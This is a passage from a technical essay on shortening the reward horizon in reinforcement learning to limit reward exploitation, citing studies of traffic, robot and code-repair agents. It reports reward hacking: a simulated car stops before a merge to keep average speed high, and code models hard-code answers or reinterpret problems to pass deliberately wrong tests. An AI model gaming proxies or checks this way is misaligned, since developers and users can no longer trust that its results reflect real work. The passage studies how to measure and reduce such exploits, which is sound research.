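A finding of no exploitation in one model may not hold for a stronger one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gave an early demonstration of this, using nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. The main experiment made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly as the agents began to behave in a different way.

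In one traffic simulation, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stopped before the merge, which left the car's passengers stuck but kept the average speed high because the more numerous highway cars kept moving fast.

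Pan and colleagues didn't vary the horizon, but the timing of the exploits they found suggests how a shorter one would have affected them. Stopping the car presumably raises the average speed almost at once, so a shorter horizon probably wouldn't help. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy ignored political cost, and the larger agent imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. The benefit of early restrictions comes later, so a short horizon would probably weaken this exploit, but it would also weaken the agent's ability to respond early to a real outbreak.

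Because drops can be sudden, a developer running a horizon test can't extrapolate a smooth trend from small models to a large one. The developer has to repeat the test at several model sizes and save checkpoints often enough to detect a rapid fall.

### When a shorter horizon makes learning easier

Shortening the horizon can improve or worsen performance on the same task, depending on the starting horizon. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained a simulated one-legged robot on episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They tested eight values of the discount factor γ, with five runs each, and scored every agent by its total undiscounted reward. The table gives the average scores, with the last column showing the results when they also trained a substitute reward.

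| γ | H | Standard training | With a substitute reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 1,474 | 1,331 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |

Under standard training, shortening the horizon from unlimited to 100 steps more than doubled the score. Shortening it from 100 to 50 steps lowered the score by 40%, and a horizon of 33 steps lowered it by 79%. A developer who tried only γ = 1 and γ = 0.99 would conclude that shorter is better, while one who tried only 0.99 and 0.97 would conclude the opposite. Tessler and Mannor attribute the poor results above 0.99 to noise that makes learning unstable, and those below it to the agent not looking far enough ahead.

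Their substitute reward recovers much of the lost foresight. A second network learns it by comparing segments of recorded runs, so that the segment with the higher total real reward also has the higher discounted substitute reward. If a flawed reward model supplied the rewards being compared, the substitute would undo the protection of a low γ. One substitute in the paper's proofs divides the reward at each time t by γᵗ, which cancels the discount. At γ = 0.9, an exploit that earns 50 points at time 10 would earn about 143 substitute points, which are worth 50 when discounted back to the start.

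#### Noise in the value estimates

Noise also explains much of what Li and colleagues found in their three robot tasks, all of which had better final scores under standard PPO with discounting than with γ = 1. The total reward over 2,000 steps varies far more between attempts than the reward over the next hundred, so the critic has trouble estimating the total. Li and colleagues therefore changed the critic to predict the spread of returns as well as the average, which makes it adjust more cautiously where returns are unpredictable.

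The table shows total reward without discounting. In the last column, one policy chose the next zone to visit and another steered the robot there.

| Task | Standard PPO, γ = 0.99 | Modified critic, γ = 1 | Separate choice of zones, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 15 zones quickly | 23.48 | 23.36 | 24.24 |
| Visit 15 zones before their deadlines | 14.15 | 16.19 | 21.95 |
| Turn six zones the same colour | 16.45 | 16.33 | 18.95 |

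With the better critic, discounting no longer had an advantage. It did worst where one missed deadline ended the episode, because an early choice could then ruin the rest of it. On a difficult map, the discounted agent always drove to the nearest zone first and usually failed soon after, while the undiscounted agent went straight to the two zones about to expire. A developer who sees a gain from lowering γ should check whether better value estimates would produce the same gain at the full horizon.

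#### Learning from recorded data

Agents that learn only from recorded data can't correct a bad estimate by trying something new. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested such algorithms on difficult tasks with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. Many stopped improving well below the best possible score, but they scaled substantially better with a shorter horizon.

This is good evidence that long horizons make learning harder, but it doesn't show that the agents ignored distant rewards. Methods in this area often divide a task into subgoals or make each value update span many steps. The agent then needs fewer chained estimates but still pursues the distant goal, so a distant exploit would still earn reward.

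*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon can also make the best policy impossible to identify. Suppose a robot picks up one of two keys and reaches a locked door 50 steps later. If training uses ten-step pieces of the recordings, and the pieces near the door don't show which key the robot is holding, then even unlimited data won't be enough to learn which key works, because no piece connects the choice of key to the result at the door.

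### Single-turn training for code repair

Code repair is the most favourable case for myopic training of language models. The model writes a program, sees the result of a failed test and tries again. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, call this task one-step recoverable, because the model can write a correct program on its next turn however bad its previous attempts were. A poor attempt therefore loses at most one turn's reward. In the terms used earlier for shallow planning, the value of the best policy hardly varies between states.

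Jain and colleagues trained a verifier to score programs, then trained Llama models to imitate the highest-scoring program for each problem. Given up to three turns, with one program per turn, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 62.3% of one set of Python problems, compared with 57.7% for a model fine-tuned on successful multi-turn runs. On a second set, it solved 57.9%, compared with 59.8% for the fine-tuned model. Neither model was trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much capability is lost by ignoring later rewards.

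*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. The researchers recorded attempts of up to three turns and cut each recording at every turn. The model being trained then wrote only the next program, and its reward was the share of hidden tests that this program passed. The table compares the trained model with two that other researchers trained by multi-turn reinforcement learning from the same starting model, Qwen3 8B. The figures are percentages of recent competition problems solved.

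| Training | First attempt | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn, GRPO | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| Multi-turn, VeRPO | 29.1 | 33.1 |
| Single-turn, *COBALT* | 26.8 | 34.9 |

The single-turn model improved more through revision, although no reward passed between turns. Chen and colleagues warn that the training data and settings also differed, so the gap isn't a controlled estimate of the effect. Their models kept improving for up to eight turns of revision, beyond the length of the recordings.

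The gains depended on how often the model could recover. Chen and colleagues grouped problems by the share of recorded runs that contained at least one correct program. Training raised the success rate from 30.1% to 57.4% on problems where that share was between 25% and 50%, but only from 2.1% to 7.9% where it was below 25%.

#### More ability and more exploitation in the same model

*COBALT* also measured a form of exploitation that single-turn training left in place. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests, so that no correct program could pass them. Models often changed their programs to fit the wrong tests, sometimes by hard-coding an answer but more often by reinterpreting the problem. An AI judge counted these errors and agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 examples.

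| Model | Before training | After training | Trained with some wrong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

Training more than tripled the number of errors in both models. Each error occurs within one turn, so shortening the horizon further would not remove it. The visible tests were always right in normal training, which probably taught the models to rely on them. Part of the increase may also come from better models writing more correct programs that they can then spoil. The comparison included no multi-turn model, so it doesn't show whether single-turn training made the problem better or worse than multi-turn training would have.

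Adding wrong tests to the training data reduced the errors, sharply for Qwen3. But Qwen3 also became more cautious about feedback and did slightly worse on the competition problems. A developer would have had to track both exploitation and success on ordinary problems to notice the growth in exploitation and the remedy's side effects.

#### Dialogue and general agents

Mistakes are harder to undo in most work with tools or people than in code repair. An agent that deletes the wrong file or sends a misleading email can't always reverse it on the next turn. Mistakes can be hard to undo in other coding tasks too, as when an agent writes the tests that will later be used to evaluate its own program.

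The earlier study of multi-turn reinforcement learning in agents concluded that it mainly improves their ability to carry out long tasks and recover from errors. *COBALT* suggests that a model can learn recovery one turn at a time if its training includes failed attempts. But to learn to carry out a long task, a model needs its early steps to get credit for what comes later. To measure how much capability is lost with a shorter horizon, a developer of a dialogue system or a general agent would need two training runs with the same model, data and compute, one that counts later turns' rewards and one that doesn't.

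### Testing on tasks of today's length

Agents now do much longer tasks than those in most of these experiments. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

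These figures measure task length, not the optimization horizon, but longer tasks make a fixed γ more restrictive. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls for each hour a person would need, so that a 12-hour task takes 120 calls. With a single reward at the end and γ = 0.99, the first call is credited with 30% of that reward. If tasks became ten times as long, the first of 1,200 calls would get practically no credit at γ = 0.99, and restoring the 30% would require γ = 0.999. A developer therefore can't reuse a value of γ from shorter tasks without retesting it.

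Time horizon estimates are too imprecise to measure lost capability. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark had few very long tasks, and many of their human completion times were guesses. A shorter optimization horizon could halve what an agent can do, and the estimate might not clearly change.

Running both agents on the same tasks gives a more sensitive comparison than running them on separate sets. Suppose the long-horizon agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and the short-horizon agent solves 50. If they worked on separate sets, a gap this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. If they worked on the same 100 tasks, with 12 that only the long-horizon agent solved and 2 that only the short-horizon agent solved, the probability would be about 1%.

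Running thousands of day-long tasks to rule out rare exploits would be very expensive. A developer could estimate the exploit rate on many shorter tasks that contain known exploits of different lengths, and measure lost capability on fewer long tasks where the reward for honest work arrives late. The starting model should already complete some of the long tasks, because the horizon's effect can't be measured on a task that every run fails. The short tasks can't rule out exploits that are possible only in longer tasks, so the developer still has to inspect the long runs for them.
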